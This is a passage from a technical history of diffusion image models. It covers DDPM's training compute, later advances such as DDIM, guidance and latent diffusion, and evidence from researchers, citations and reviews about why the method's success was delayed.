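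*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* set the chain length, learning rate, batch size and weight-averaging rate without a sweep, and trained each final model only once. It tuned other settings mostly on CIFAR-10 and reused them for the larger images, so most of the search avoided the runs that needed more compute.

Changing one setting at a time and training every version to completion would have taken about 15 runs, or roughly a week on the TPU and three months on four Titan X cards. Testing every combination of schedule, dropout, optimiser and mirroring would have taken 60 runs, which is less than four weeks on the TPU and about a year on the four cards. Early tests may well have been shorter than full runs, which would lower these totals, but the totals also leave out failed runs that the paper didn't report.

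Those failures can account for most of a project's compute. The StyleGAN2 paper reports that the whole project used about 51 years of computing time on a single V100. Training the main face model took about ten days on eight of these GPUs, so the project used more than 200 times as much compute as that run. At the same ratio, the work behind DDPM's CIFAR-10 result would have taken more than three years on four Titan X cards. The ratio was probably lower for DDPM, which came from a small university group rather than a large industrial project, but Ho and colleagues give no total.

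Ho and colleagues, who worked at Berkeley, did not have to buy their hardware because Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud provided the TPUs. A 2015 group with four GPUs of its own could have matched the final run, but each full-length experiment would have taken about 13 times as long.

But experiments that used less compute would have been enough to answer many of the same questions. Fang and colleagues trained a narrower CIFAR-10 network from scratch, with 19.8 million parameters and 3.4 billion multiply-adds per pass, and sampled from it in 100 steps.

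| Network | Training steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower network | 100,000 | 9.88 |
| Narrower network | 500,000 | 5.68 |
| Narrower network | 800,000 | 5.39 |
| Full DDPM network | 800,000 | 4.19 |

If the batch size was again 128, the shortest of these runs took about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is 7% of DDPM's training compute and little more than half of AlexNet's, or about a day and a half on one Titan X. Its FID of 9.88 is still far better than the 21.7 of SNGAN, a leading GAN from 2018. More compute clearly improved the images, but a short run was enough to achieve most of the improvement over earlier methods.

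A 2015 group could therefore have tried dozens of variants in a few months if it judged them early. In DDPM's ablation, the full bound and the simplified loss differed fourfold in FID by the end of training, and a gap that large would probably have been visible much earlier. Limited compute for experiments therefore probably didn't prevent a group from finding the new loss on CIFAR-10. It could still have slowed the search considerably, because a group that didn't know which change mattered would have had to test many that didn't.

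### Compute inherited from other research

DDPM also benefited from experiments in other projects, whose researchers had trained many networks to find the designs it reused: residual blocks, the PixelCNN++ layout, attention layers and group normalisation. One could argue that the compute used in those experiments should count towards DDPM's total, because the 2020 network would not have existed without it.

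Nobody can reliably estimate how much compute went into developing the designs that DDPM reused. The same designs went into classifiers, translation systems and many other models, and there is no obvious way to assign diffusion its share. The amount was probably large compared with DDPM's own training run. A single training run of VGG used more than twice as much compute, and researchers who develop such networks usually train many versions.

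A group that wanted to build this network in 2015 would have needed compute as well as good ideas to discover most of its parts. All the parts had been published by 2018, so from then on diffusion researchers needed compute only for their own training runs.

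## Guidance, faster sampling and the growth of compute after 2020

DDPM matched the best GANs on 32-by-32 images but not on larger ones, and it needed 1,000 runs of its network to generate one image. Over the next two years, researchers made sampling much faster, surpassed GANs on large photographs and built text-to-image systems. Some of these advances changed only a formula, while others used far more compute than DDPM.

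### Noise in continuous time

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, replaced the chain of noising steps with a continuous process. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes how an image x changes over a very short time dt:

dx = f(x, t) dt + g(t) dw

The drift f is the predictable part of the change, dw is a fresh Gaussian draw with variance dt, and g(t) sets how much of it enters the image. A DDPM step multiplies the image by √(1 − β), which is close to 1 − β/2 when β is small, and adds noise of variance β. As the steps become shorter and more numerous, the chain turns into

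dx = −½ β(t) x dt + √β(t) dw

NCSN's noising process has no drift, because it adds noise without shrinking the image.

In 1982 Brian Anderson proved that a process of this kind, run backward in time, follows another SDE:

dx = [ f(x, t) − g(t)² · ∇ log pₜ(x) ] dt + g(t) dw̄

Here dt is negative, dw̄ is the noise in reversed time, and pₜ is the density of the noisy images at time t. The forward process fixes f and g, so the score ∇ log pₜ is the only unknown, and both DDPM and NCSN learn it. Yang Song and colleagues also derived a deterministic equation, the probability flow ODE (ordinary differential equation), which gives the same distribution of images at every moment:

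dx = [ f(x, t) − ½ g(t)² · ∇ log pₜ(x) ] dt

With DDPM's f and g, one short backward step of the deterministic equation changes the image by ½βx + ½βs, where s is the score. The same step of the stochastic equation changes it by ½βx + βs + √β · z, where z is fresh noise. The difference, ½βs + √β · z, is exactly a Langevin update. A DDPM step therefore combines a move to the next lower noise level with a Langevin update, while NCSN's sampler used only Langevin updates.

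This difference greatly affected image quality. With a DDPM-style model, 1,000 DDPM steps gave a CIFAR-10 FID of 3.24, while 2,000 Langevin updates with the same network gave 19.06. For an NCSN-style model, the two scores were 4.98 and 20.43. The sampler therefore probably caused a good part of NCSN's poor FID in 2019, although the original NCSN spread its updates differently, with 100 at each of ten noise levels.

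Better networks and samplers then narrowed the gap between the two methods. The best NCSN-style network reached an FID of 2.45 and the best DDPM-style network 2.78. Training in continuous time and doubling the number of layers lowered these scores to 2.20 and 2.41, though the added layers required more compute.

The deterministic equation can run in either direction, so it also gives exact probabilities. Yang Song and colleagues reported 2.99 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images with uniform noise added, without training on the variational bound.

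### Fewer steps from the same network

Jiaming Song and colleagues found that a trained DDPM does not have to visit every step when it generates an image. Its loss depends on the distribution of the noisy image at each step given the original, but not on how neighbouring steps are linked. Many noising processes share those distributions and differ only in the links, so one network can serve all of them. The deterministic version, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model), first estimates the clean image:

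x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √ᾱₜ

It then adds the estimated noise back in the amount that suits an earlier step k:

x_k = √ᾱ_k · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

Suppose a colour value is 0.80 at step 500 and the network estimates its noise as 0.90. At that step, DDPM's schedule multiplies the clean value by 0.28 and the noise by 0.96, so the estimated clean value is (0.80 − 0.96 × 0.90)/0.28, or about −0.23. At step 400 the multipliers are 0.44 and 0.90, so the new value is 0.44 × (−0.23) + 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71. The sampler has moved 100 steps with one run of the network.

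The table gives CIFAR-10 FIDs for different numbers of sampling steps, all from one trained network. The second row uses the larger of the two reverse variances that Ho and colleagues considered, and the third uses the smaller.

| Sampler | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 13.36 | 6.84 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |
| DDPM, larger variance | 367.43 | 133.37 | 32.72 | 9.99 | 3.17 |
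| DDPM, smaller variance | 41.07 | 18.36 | 8.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 |

DDPM still gives the best quality at 1,000 steps, but DDIM loses little quality at 50. Sampling time is proportional to the number of steps. A 2080 Ti needed 20 hours to generate 50,000 small images with 1,000 steps, so it would need about 24 minutes with 20 steps. On the 2015 Titan X, the time for the same images would fall from nearly four days to about two hours.

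DDIM is purely a reformulation, since it changes neither the network nor its training. It came too late to explain DDPM's success, but it shows that an idea can reduce the compute that experiments need. Its derivation is Gaussian algebra, so someone could have found the method years earlier.

### Learned variances and a slower schedule

In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Nichol and Dhariwal returned to the learned variances that Ho and colleagues had abandoned. They had the network output a number v for each colour value and used it to interpolate between the upper variance βₜ and the lower one β̃ₜ:

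Σ = exp( v · log βₜ + (1 − v) · log β̃ₜ )

The simplified loss gives no information about the variance, so "Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" added the full variational bound to it with a weight of 0.001. The paper also stopped this term from affecting the predicted mean.

The variance hardly matters over most of a full chain, but it does when the sampler skips steps. At step 500 of DDPM's schedule, the two variances differ by about 0.1% for a single step and by about 13% for a jump to step 400. With learned variances, models trained with 4,000 steps reached a nearly optimal FID in 100 sampling steps. DDIM did better with fewer than 50 steps and worse with more.

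The second change was a noise schedule based on a cosine:

ᾱₜ = F(t)/F(0), where F(t) = cos²( (t/T + 0.008)/1.008 · π/2 )

On small images, the last part of DDPM's linear schedule is almost pure noise. A model trained with this schedule performed only slightly worse when the sampler skipped the first fifth of the reverse process. *Generative Models*, a 2026 survey, also notes that the linear schedule discards signal faster than necessary. Halfway through the chain, the cosine schedule keeps 70% of a colour value's original size, compared with 28% for DDPM's schedule.

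The cosine schedule is also close to the fixed schedule in the 2015 paper's footnote, in which ᾱₜ falls linearly as (T − t)/T. Nichol and Dhariwal designed the cosine schedule so that ᾱₜ falls linearly in the middle and flattens at both ends. DDPM had departed from a good schedule that was already published.

The following results are for ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. All the models use 4,000 noise levels.

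| Training iterations | Schedule | Objective | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | linear | simplified loss | 3.77 | 31.3 |
| 200,000 | cosine | simplified loss | 3.68 | 27.0 |
| 200,000 | cosine | simplified loss + 0.001 × bound | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| 200,000 | cosine | full bound | 3.57 | 56.7 |
| 1.5 million | cosine | simplified loss + 0.001 × bound | 3.57 | 19.2 |
| 1.5 million | cosine | full bound | 3.53 | 40.1 |

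The cosine schedule lowered FID by 4.3 points, while training 7.5 times as long lowered it by 8.8. But more training did not make up for the wrong loss weights. After 1.5 million iterations, the model trained on the full bound had a worse FID than the model trained on the combined loss had after 200,000. On CIFAR-10, with the simplified loss, the cosine schedule improved bits per dimension from 3.37 to 3.26 but slightly worsened FID, from 2.90 to 3.05.

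Network size mattered too. On the same photographs with class labels, a model with 100 million parameters had an FID of 6.92, worse than the 4.06 of BigGAN-deep, a GAN. A model with 270 million parameters reached 2.92, but it trained for fewer iterations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. In a separate test with four network widths, FID fell roughly as a power law in training compute.

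### Steering with a classifier

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) suggested two reasons why GANs were still ahead on large, varied collections of photographs. Researchers had refined GAN architectures for years, and GANs could trade variety for more convincing images. Classifier guidance let diffusion models make a similar trade.

The method needs a classifier trained on noisy images, which estimates the probability of a label y, such as "lorry". By Bayes' rule, a reverse step that respects the label should draw the next image x from a density proportional to p(x | xₜ) · p(y | x). The diffusion model supplies the first factor, a narrow Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². Across such a narrow range the logarithm of the second factor is nearly a straight line with slope g, the gradient of log p(y | x) at μ. For one colour value, the logarithm of the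 product is therefore

−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + g(x − μ) = −(x − μ − σ²g)²/(2σ²) + ½σ²g²

plus a constant. The right-hand side describes a Gaussian with the same variance, whose mean has moved by σ²g. For a whole image with covariance Σ, and with a guidance scale γ that multiplies the gradient, the rule is

guided mean = μ + γ · Σ · g

With a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 3, the mean moves by 0.03. This is less than a third of the standard deviation of the step's random noise, but these shifts add up over the chain.

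A guidance scale γ above 1 has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power γ. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, a scale of 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.5, and a scale of 10 favours it by a factor of 58. Dhariwal and Nichol found that a model trained without labels needed a scale above 1. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested class, but the images did not visibly match it.

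The table shows the results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the model covers.

| Model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
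| Diffusion, trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Diffusion, trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| BigGAN-deep | – | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |

The diffusion model did worse than BigGAN-deep without guidance but better with a guidance scale of 1. At 512 by 512 pixels, guidance lowered its FID from 23.24 to 7.72, slightly better than the GAN's 8.43. At 128 by 128, however, the unguided model was already about level with the GAN, with an FID of 5.91 against 6.02, and guidance halved its score to 2.97.

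FID may exaggerate the benefit of guidance, because both rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet. sFID, a variant that uses features that preserve spatial layout, did not change at 128 by 128 pixels. But it improved at the two larger sizes, from 6.02 to 5.25 and from 10.19 to 6.57, so the gain there is not only an artefact of the measure.

### The same formula in 2015

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already worked out how to steer a diffusion model. They wanted to multiply a trained model's distribution by a second function r(x), which is large for images with some desired property. If r is smooth, it changes little over the width of one reverse step, and its only effect is to move the mean:

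new mean = f_μ + f_Σ · ∇ log r

Setting r(x) = p(y | x) turns this into classifier guidance with a scale of 1. Dhariwal and Nichol credit the 2015 paper and retrace its derivation. Yang Song and colleagues had already used the continuous version to generate CIFAR-10 images of a chosen class by adding the classifier's gradient to the score.

The 2015 examples were denoising and inpainting, and neither used class labels. For denoising, r described how well a clean image agreed with a noisy copy, and the model removed noise of variance 1 from CIFAR-10 photographs. For inpainting, r fixed the known pixels around the hole in a bark photograph. A function that fixes pixels exactly is not smooth, so the inpainting example multiplied r directly into each step and did not need the approximation.

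Yang Song and colleagues had also trained their classifier on images with different amounts of noise, so the main addition to the formula in 2021 was a scale that could exceed 1, which required no new mathematics. But guidance could not make up for too little training. After 250,000 iterations, the guided ImageNet model had an FID of 12.21, worse than the fully trained model without guidance. The 2015 formula would therefore have been much less useful with the networks of its time.

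### Guidance without a classifier

Classifier guidance needs a second network, a classifier, and following its gradient could make the classifier more confident about an image's class without improving the image. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans compare the procedure to an adversarial attack, which changes an image to mislead a classifier. They also ask whether guided models do well on classifier-based metrics because they have started to resemble GANs.

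Its solution is to train one diffusion network both with and without labels, by hiding the label in a random fraction of the training examples. Bayes' rule says that the gradient of log p(y | x) is the score given the label minus the score without it. The network can therefore supply the classifier's gradient itself. In terms of predicted noise, the formula is

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − w · ε_θ(xₜ, t)

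where w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 this is ordinary sampling with a label, and a positive w pushes the estimate further in the direction in which the label had moved it.

The earlier example had a colour value of 0.80 at step 500. If the network estimates the noise as 0.90 without a label and 0.80 with the label "lorry", then with w = 2 the guided estimate is 3 × 0.80 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.60. The implied clean value is −0.23 without the label, 0.11 with it and 0.80 with guidance, so if this is the red channel, guidance makes the pixel much redder than the label alone does.

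Larger guidance weights make images more typical of their class and less varied. Ho and Salimans got their best FIDs with weights of 0.1 or 0.3 and their best Inception scores with weights of 4 or more, as expected, since FID is more sensitive to missing variety. They also produced very high-quality images without using a classifier to steer them, which partly addresses the worry about classifiers.

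Classifier-free guidance removes the need to train a classifier, but each sampling step needs two evaluations of the network instead of one. It also works with a caption in place of the label, so a text-to-image system can use it without a separate model to score noisy images.

### Guidance compared with better networks

How much guidance and architecture each contributed in 2021 depends on the dataset. Dhariwal and Nichol used no guidance for the LSUN photographs, so the whole gain there came from the network and its training. On LSUN cats, FID fell from DDPM's 17.1 to 5.57, better than StyleGAN2's 7.25. Training took the equivalent of 92 days on a single V100 GPU. Assuming the 36% utilisation measured for their ImageNet network at the same image size, that is about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, twice the estimate for DDPM's cat model. Because FID fell by about two-thirds with only twice the compute,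 the improvement seems to have come more from a better design and training recipe than from a longer run.

The architecture ablation used ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. After 1.2 million iterations, the starting network had an FID of 13.21. The changes below are relative to that score.

| Change to the network | Change in FID |
|---|---|
| More layers, fewer channels | −0.48 |
| Four attention heads instead of one | −0.82 |
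| Attention at three resolutions instead of one | −0.66 |
| BigGAN's blocks for shrinking and enlarging | −1.21 |
| Rescaled residual connections | +0.25 |
| Heads, attention and BigGAN blocks together | −3.00 |

Together, the changes lowered FID by 23%, and one of them came directly from a GAN. In a separate test, changing how the network receives the step number and class label also lowered FID, from 15.08 to 13.06. Guidance reduced FID by 50% at 128 pixels, 58% at 256 and 67% at 512, making it the largest single improvement on ImageNet that these experiments isolate.

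Generating a small image and enlarging it with a second diffusion model also helped. At 256 pixels, this lowered the unguided score from 10.94 to 7.49, and adding guidance lowered it to 3.94. At 512 pixels, the score was 9.96 with enlargement alone and 3.85 with enlargement and guidance.

Guidance also saved training compute. At 256 by 256 pixels, the guided model had an FID of 7.95 after 500,000 iterations, better than the unguided model's 10.94 after 1.98 million. The shorter run takes about 231 V100-days, plus 46 for the classifier, compared with 916 for the full run. By this measure, guidance, which uses a formula from 2015, reduced the training compute needed by at least a factor of three.

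### Training costs beside those of GANs

Dhariwal and Nichol estimated the compute used for their models and for the GANs they compared them with. The BigGAN-deep figures are rough because they are based on its developers' estimates of TPU time and on the assumption that two TPU v3 days equal one V100-day.

| Images | Model | V100-days | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN Horse, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | 130 | 3.84 |
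| | diffusion | 116 | 2.57 |
| LSUN Cat, 256×256 | StyleGAN2 | 115 | 7.25 |
| | diffusion | 92 | 5.57 |
| ImageNet, 128×128 | BigGAN-deep | 64–128 | 6.02 |
| | guided diffusion, short run | 63 | 5.67 |
| | guided diffusion, full run | 530 | 3.09 |
| ImageNet, 256×256 | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 |
| | guided diffusion with enlargement, short run | 126 | 4.93 |
| | guided diffusion, full run | 962 | 4.59 |
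| ImageNet, 512×512 | BigGAN-deep | 256–512 | 8.43 |
| | guided diffusion with enlargement, short run | 198 | 7.59 |
| | guided diffusion with enlargement, full run | 1,914 | 3.85 |

Diffusion models could beat the GANs with the same compute or less. Reaching the much lower FIDs at 128 and 512 pixels took roughly four times the upper compute estimates for the GANs. At 256 pixels, upsampling was the better use of compute, since the short run came close to the full one with about an eighth of the V100-days.

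These totals cover only the final models, not the ablations. The first version of the training code used 20% to 30% of the V100s' capacity, and optimising it raised this to around 40% for the smaller images.

### Latent diffusion and large products

Working on every pixel of a large image wastes compute on details that viewers barely notice. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues addressed this in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2022). They trained an autoencoder to compress images into small grids of numbers, then trained the diffusion model on those grids. The autoencoder's decoder turns each generated grid back into an image.

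Stable Diffusion, which uses this method, compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 values to 16,384, a factor of 48. The method fits Ho and colleagues' finding that most of the bits in DDPM's codes describe invisible detail. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Rombach and colleagues reached an FID of 3.60 with classifier-free guidance and 271 V100-days of training, less than a third of what the full pixel-based run had used.

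Total compute rose even as the compute needed per image fell, because developers trained larger models on far more images. The model card for the first Stable Diffusion lists 150,000 GPU-hours on A100s, and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, put the cost at about $600,000 at market prices. In 2025 Alibaba reported 314,000 GPU-hours on H800s, or about $630,000, for its image model Z-Image. The same year, ByteDance reported 665,000 GPU-hours on H100s for Seaweed-7B, a video model that it presented as economical to train.

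The table converts these figures to FLOP. The ImageNet figure comes from Dhariwal and Nichol's throughput measurements, and the last three are based on an assumed utilisation of 30%.

| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Multiple of DDPM's CIFAR-10 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| DDPM, LSUN Bedroom | 2020 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 61 |
| Guided diffusion, ImageNet 256×256 | 2021 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 900 |
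| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 5 × 10²² | 14,000 |
| Z-Image | 2025 | 3 × 10²³ | 90,000 |
| Seaweed-7B | 2025 | 7 × 10²³ | 190,000 |

Diffusion needed far more compute to become a mass-market product than to become competitive. Once the recipe was known, the competitive CIFAR-10 result would have taken about six days on four good GPUs of 2015. Stable Diffusion would have taken more than ten months on a thousand of the same GPUs. A missing idea could plausibly have delayed the CIFAR-10 result, but no change to the loss would have let a university group train Stable Diffusion in 2015.

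Training a model on the scale of Stable Diffusion was already possible by 2020. GPT-3, a language model released that year, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, six times as much as Stable Diffusion. Companies could therefore have afforded to train a large diffusion model as soon as they had reason to think it would work, and DDPM's results on small images gave them that reason.

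## What the researchers and the publication record say about the delay

Before DDPM, the laboratories that could afford to train a large diffusion model had little reason to try. The researchers behind the method have described how they saw it at the time, mostly in interviews after diffusion became famous. Papers from 2015 to 2019 and the reviews of DDPM are better evidence in one respect, because their writers didn't yet know whether diffusion would succeed.

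### What the researchers remember

Sohl-Dickstein was a postdoc at Stanford with a side interest in thermodynamics when he devised the method. In *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2023), he recalls squinting at the first outputs and thinking that a coloured blob looked like a truck. He had spent months searching patterns of pixels for structure, and these outputs had far more than anything he had made before. He was very excited, but he told the magazine, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting."

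The magazine's view that the 2015 model was far behind GANs is partly hindsight, because GANs pulled ahead just after the diffusion preprint came out in March 2015. LAPGAN, a GAN that builds an image up from coarse to fine, followed in June. In its developers' tests, people mistook about 40% of its CIFAR-10 images for real ones, compared with 10% for an ordinary GAN. *Diffusion Without Tears*, an introduction to the subject from the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, calls the 2015 images impressive for their time.

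Song was a doctoral student, also at Stanford, when he and Ermon wrote the 2019 paper on NCSN. "I was not aware of diffusion models at all," he told Quanta Magazine. After the paper came out, Sohl-Dickstein emailed him to point out how closely their models were connected. But the published paper does discuss the 2015 method, though only to describe it as hard to scale. Song and Ermon may have added the passage during revision, or Song may be remembering the months when he was working out the idea. By the end of 2020, he and Sohl-Dickstein had written the paper on stochastic differential equations together.

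Ho had recently finished his doctoral work at Berkeley. To get the field's attention, he says, "I needed to make the model generate great-looking samples." The two papers' abstracts are consistent with his account. Ho and colleagues begin theirs with high-quality image synthesis. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had promised a flexible model that allowed fast learning, sampling and probability evaluation, and did not mention image quality.

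None of the three mentions a shortage of computing power for training. The article's complaints about speed concern sampling, which was much too slow in 2015 and painfully slow in Song's model. The lack of complaints about training is only weak evidence that computing power didn't contribute to the delay, since the article is a short history for general readers, and people explaining a success may well remember their ideas better than the hardware they used. The article also says that Ho drew on Song's ideas and other advances in neural networks, so better architectures may have played a part.

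Slater Stich, a partner at Bain Capital Ventures, interviewed Sohl-Dickstein, Song and Dieleman for the firm's podcast series *History of Diffusion* (2025). According to the firm's introduction, Song said that he and his co-authors had not expected the equation for reversing the noise to be so simple. Anderson had proved it in 1982. Their surprise came after DDPM and so can't explain the delay, but it shows how easily researchers could miss useful mathematics from another field.

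### Whether the 2015 paper was dormant

The magazine describes the method as "dormant" before Song and Ho took it up. Researchers who study citations use a similar term, "sleeping beauty", for a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, Anthony van Raan identified such papers by the length of the sleep, the average number of citations during it, and the number in the four years after it. About 0.01% of papers published in a given year met his thresholds. A later study of more than 22 million papers found that delayed recognition varies continuously, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

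A newer measure, the beauty coefficient, needs no thresholds. *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince* illustrates it with a graph of a paper's citations per year. Let cₜ be the number of citations at age t, and m the age at which the number peaks. A straight line from the first year to the peak has the height

ℓₜ = c₀ + (c_m − c₀) · t/m

and the coefficient adds up how far the paper falls below that line:

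B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

The paper wakes at the age when its curve is farthest from the line.

This coefficient would be a poor test of whether researchers ignored the 2015 paper. For a paper with no citations until after age 5 and a peak of 100 at age 10, the first five years after publication would contribute 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50 = 150 to B. For a paper with 50 citations a year over the same period and a peak of 5,000 at age 10, they would contribute about 149. Those years add nearly the same amount to both scores, although only the second paper had a steady audience. Diffusion became so popular after 2020 that its founding paper could get a high coefficient even if many people had read it from the start.

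At least eight papers before DDPM compared their results with the 2015 diffusion model or discussed it as related work. Most were about probability models, and two, on infusion training and variational walkback, pursued the idea of generating images by gradually removing noise.

| Year | Work | What it did with the 2015 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | RIDE | matched, then beat, its score on dead leaves |
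| 2016 | PixelRNN | listed it at 4.20 bits per dimension |
| 2016 | Gated PixelCNN | repeated the 4.20 |
| 2016 | Inverse autoregressive flow | listed it at 5.40, without converting the units |
| 2017 | PixelCNN++ | also listed it at 5.40 |
| 2017 | Infusion training | trained a shorter denoising chain |
| 2017 | Variational walkback | trained a chain to retrace its own steps |
| 2019 | NCSN | called it hard to scale |

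Google DeepMind researchers wrote the PixelRNN and Gated PixelCNN papers, and OpenAI researchers wrote the next two in the table, so people at two of the best-equipped laboratories knew of diffusion and had it in their own results tables. They treated it as an older score to beat. The unit error may have discouraged some readers, though nobody has said that it did.

Sohl-Dickstein kept promoting the method for a while, giving talks in Kyoto and, in March 2017, at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. The slides for the RIKEN talk, *Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2017), open with the promise of unsupervised learning, such as finding unknown features and working with new kinds of data. The Kyoto slides open the same way. Both audiences would have heard about a general tool for modelling data before anything about pictures.

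He was also working on methods that competed with diffusion. In 2016 he co-wrote the papers on Real NVP, a flow that beat the diffusion model's corrected likelihood by 0.7 bits per dimension, and on unrolled GANs, a way to make GAN training more stable.

### Two attempts in 2017

Florian Bordes, Sina Honari and Pascal Vincent developed infusion training. Their model starts from random noise and denoises it over a small number of steps. During training, the program runs this chain but replaces some randomly chosen pixel values with those of a real photograph, and the fraction replaced grows from step to step. The network learns to predict the photograph from these mixtures. At generation time, it produces an image without any pixels from a real photograph. Bordes and his co-authors described the samples as competitive with those of a basic GAN.

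Vincent proved in 2011 that a denoising network learns the score. In 2017 he helped build a generator that removed noise in stages, with the 2015 diffusion paper as a precedent. But its training method, infusion training, mixes in parts of a photograph, whereas his theorem concerns removing Gaussian noise. The 2017 paper also did not turn the theorem into a loss over many noise levels, which Song and Ermon did in 2019.

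Surya Ganguli worked on both the first diffusion paper and variational walkback. For the latter, he and Anirudh Goyal, Nan Rosemary Ke and Yoshua Bengio trained a network that generates samples when applied repeatedly. Training starts with a real image and applies the network to move away from it, with more randomness at each step. The network then learns to reverse each step. Because the steps away from the image are no longer fixed Gaussian noise, variational walkback lacks diffusion's exact formula for the reverse step given the original image. The researchers tested it on digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, and reported better samples than earlier methods of the same type. Those earlier methods were weak, however, and the new images were still blurry compared with those from GANs.

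Both projects favoured short chains. This was sensible because each extra step slowed sampling, but it led researchers away from the long chains that later worked in DDPM. Slow hardware may therefore have influenced which ideas people tried, even though researchers had enough compute for the final CIFAR-10 run.

### What the reviewers of DDPM thought was new

Ho and colleagues submitted DDPM to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the four reviews are public. The first reviewer called diffusion an intriguing idea that had never matched the quality of other generative models, and praised the paper for showing that it could. The second singled out the link between diffusion and denoising score matching. The third liked the weighted bound and the evidence that it produced good images. The fourth listed the paper's strengths as "Simple idea with reasonably good result".

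The reviewers found it hard to identify the source of the improvement. The second reviewer thought DDPM's training and sampling algorithms were very similar to NCSN's and asked why the results were so much better. The possible reasons that reviewer listed included the number of noise levels, the noise schedule, the network and the step sizes used in sampling. The meta-review, which sums up the case for acceptance, described DDPM as the same algorithm as NCSN with different hyperparameters and a different architecture, but called the link between the two methods novel.

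In their reply, Ho and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to training their sampler directly, whereas NCSN's sampler settings were chosen after training. They also named the U-Net with self-attention, the scaling of the inputs, and a forward process that destroys the image completely. Their network was only slightly larger, with 35.7 million parameters to NCSN's 29.7 million. In Yang Song's later experiments, switching from Langevin updates to DDPM steps greatly improved FID with the same network. This supports the emphasis on the sampler, but it doesn't show that the way the sampler was trained made the difference.

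The DDPM and NCSN losses both weight the noise error equally at every level. The second reviewer, though well informed, thought DDPM had removed the weighting that NCSN used. That reviewer was comparing the two papers side by side, so it is less surprising that people who read only one of them missed this too.

The fourth reviewer assumed that diffusion models generally underfit and asked why reweighting the bound should improve the images. Convolutional DRAW in 2016 and β-VAE in 2017 had already changed the weights in a VAE's bound, which affected the quality of their samples, but nobody had done the same with diffusion models.

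The third reviewer wanted to see images from the original diffusion model next to the new ones. Ho and his co-authors replied that the versions in their ablation that predict the mean were the original model, rebuilt with a modern network.

The meta-reviewer suggested that such a low FID might mean the model had memorised its training images, and asked for a score against test images. The published paper reports that score as 5.24. The first reviewer and the meta-reviewer also worried about computing time, and the second reviewer asked how long training took. None of them suggested that DDPM had succeeded because it used more compute than earlier work.

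### Which explanations fit, and what compute would have changed

GANs drew attention away from diffusion. In their late 2020 paper on DDIM, Song and colleagues still wrote that GANs produced better images than VAEs, autoregressive models and flows. But they also listed the familiar weaknesses of GANs, and those weaknesses gave researchers a reason to look for alternatives. More compute might not have shifted attention to diffusion, because GANs benefited from it too, as BigGAN showed.

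The way researchers measured progress is a better explanation for the first two years. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues listed being able to calculate the probability of the whole chain as an advantage of their model, and later papers compared it with others on likelihood. The Inception score appeared in 2016 and FID in 2017. A team that judged models only by bits per dimension would have rejected DDPM's most important change, dropping the bound's weights, because it made that score slightly worse, and more compute would only have made the team more confident in the wrong choice.

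FID was also biased against this kind of model. A reviewer of *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models*, the follow-up to NCSN at the same conference as DDPM, noted that others had already observed FID's sensitivity to noise. The 2015 sampler and the original NCSN both left a little noise in their final images, so early FID scores might have been worse than the images looked. But researchers could always look at the images, and after 2017 they had a standard score for image quality. Poor measurement therefore explains the delay from 2017 to 2020 much less well than the delay before it.

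Separate research communities are the more likely cause of that later delay. appliedAI's *Denoising diffusion and score-based generative models* notes that the connection between the two methods at first seemed superficial because they differed in training and sampling. In Sony AI's *On Writing The Principles of Diffusion Models*, Jesse Lai says that researchers from different backgrounds kept rediscovering the same concept under different names. Dieleman writes that diffusion models can be seen as autoencoders, latent-variable models, flows, recurrent networks and autoregressive models, among other things, which suggests that many groups might have considered them part of their own field.

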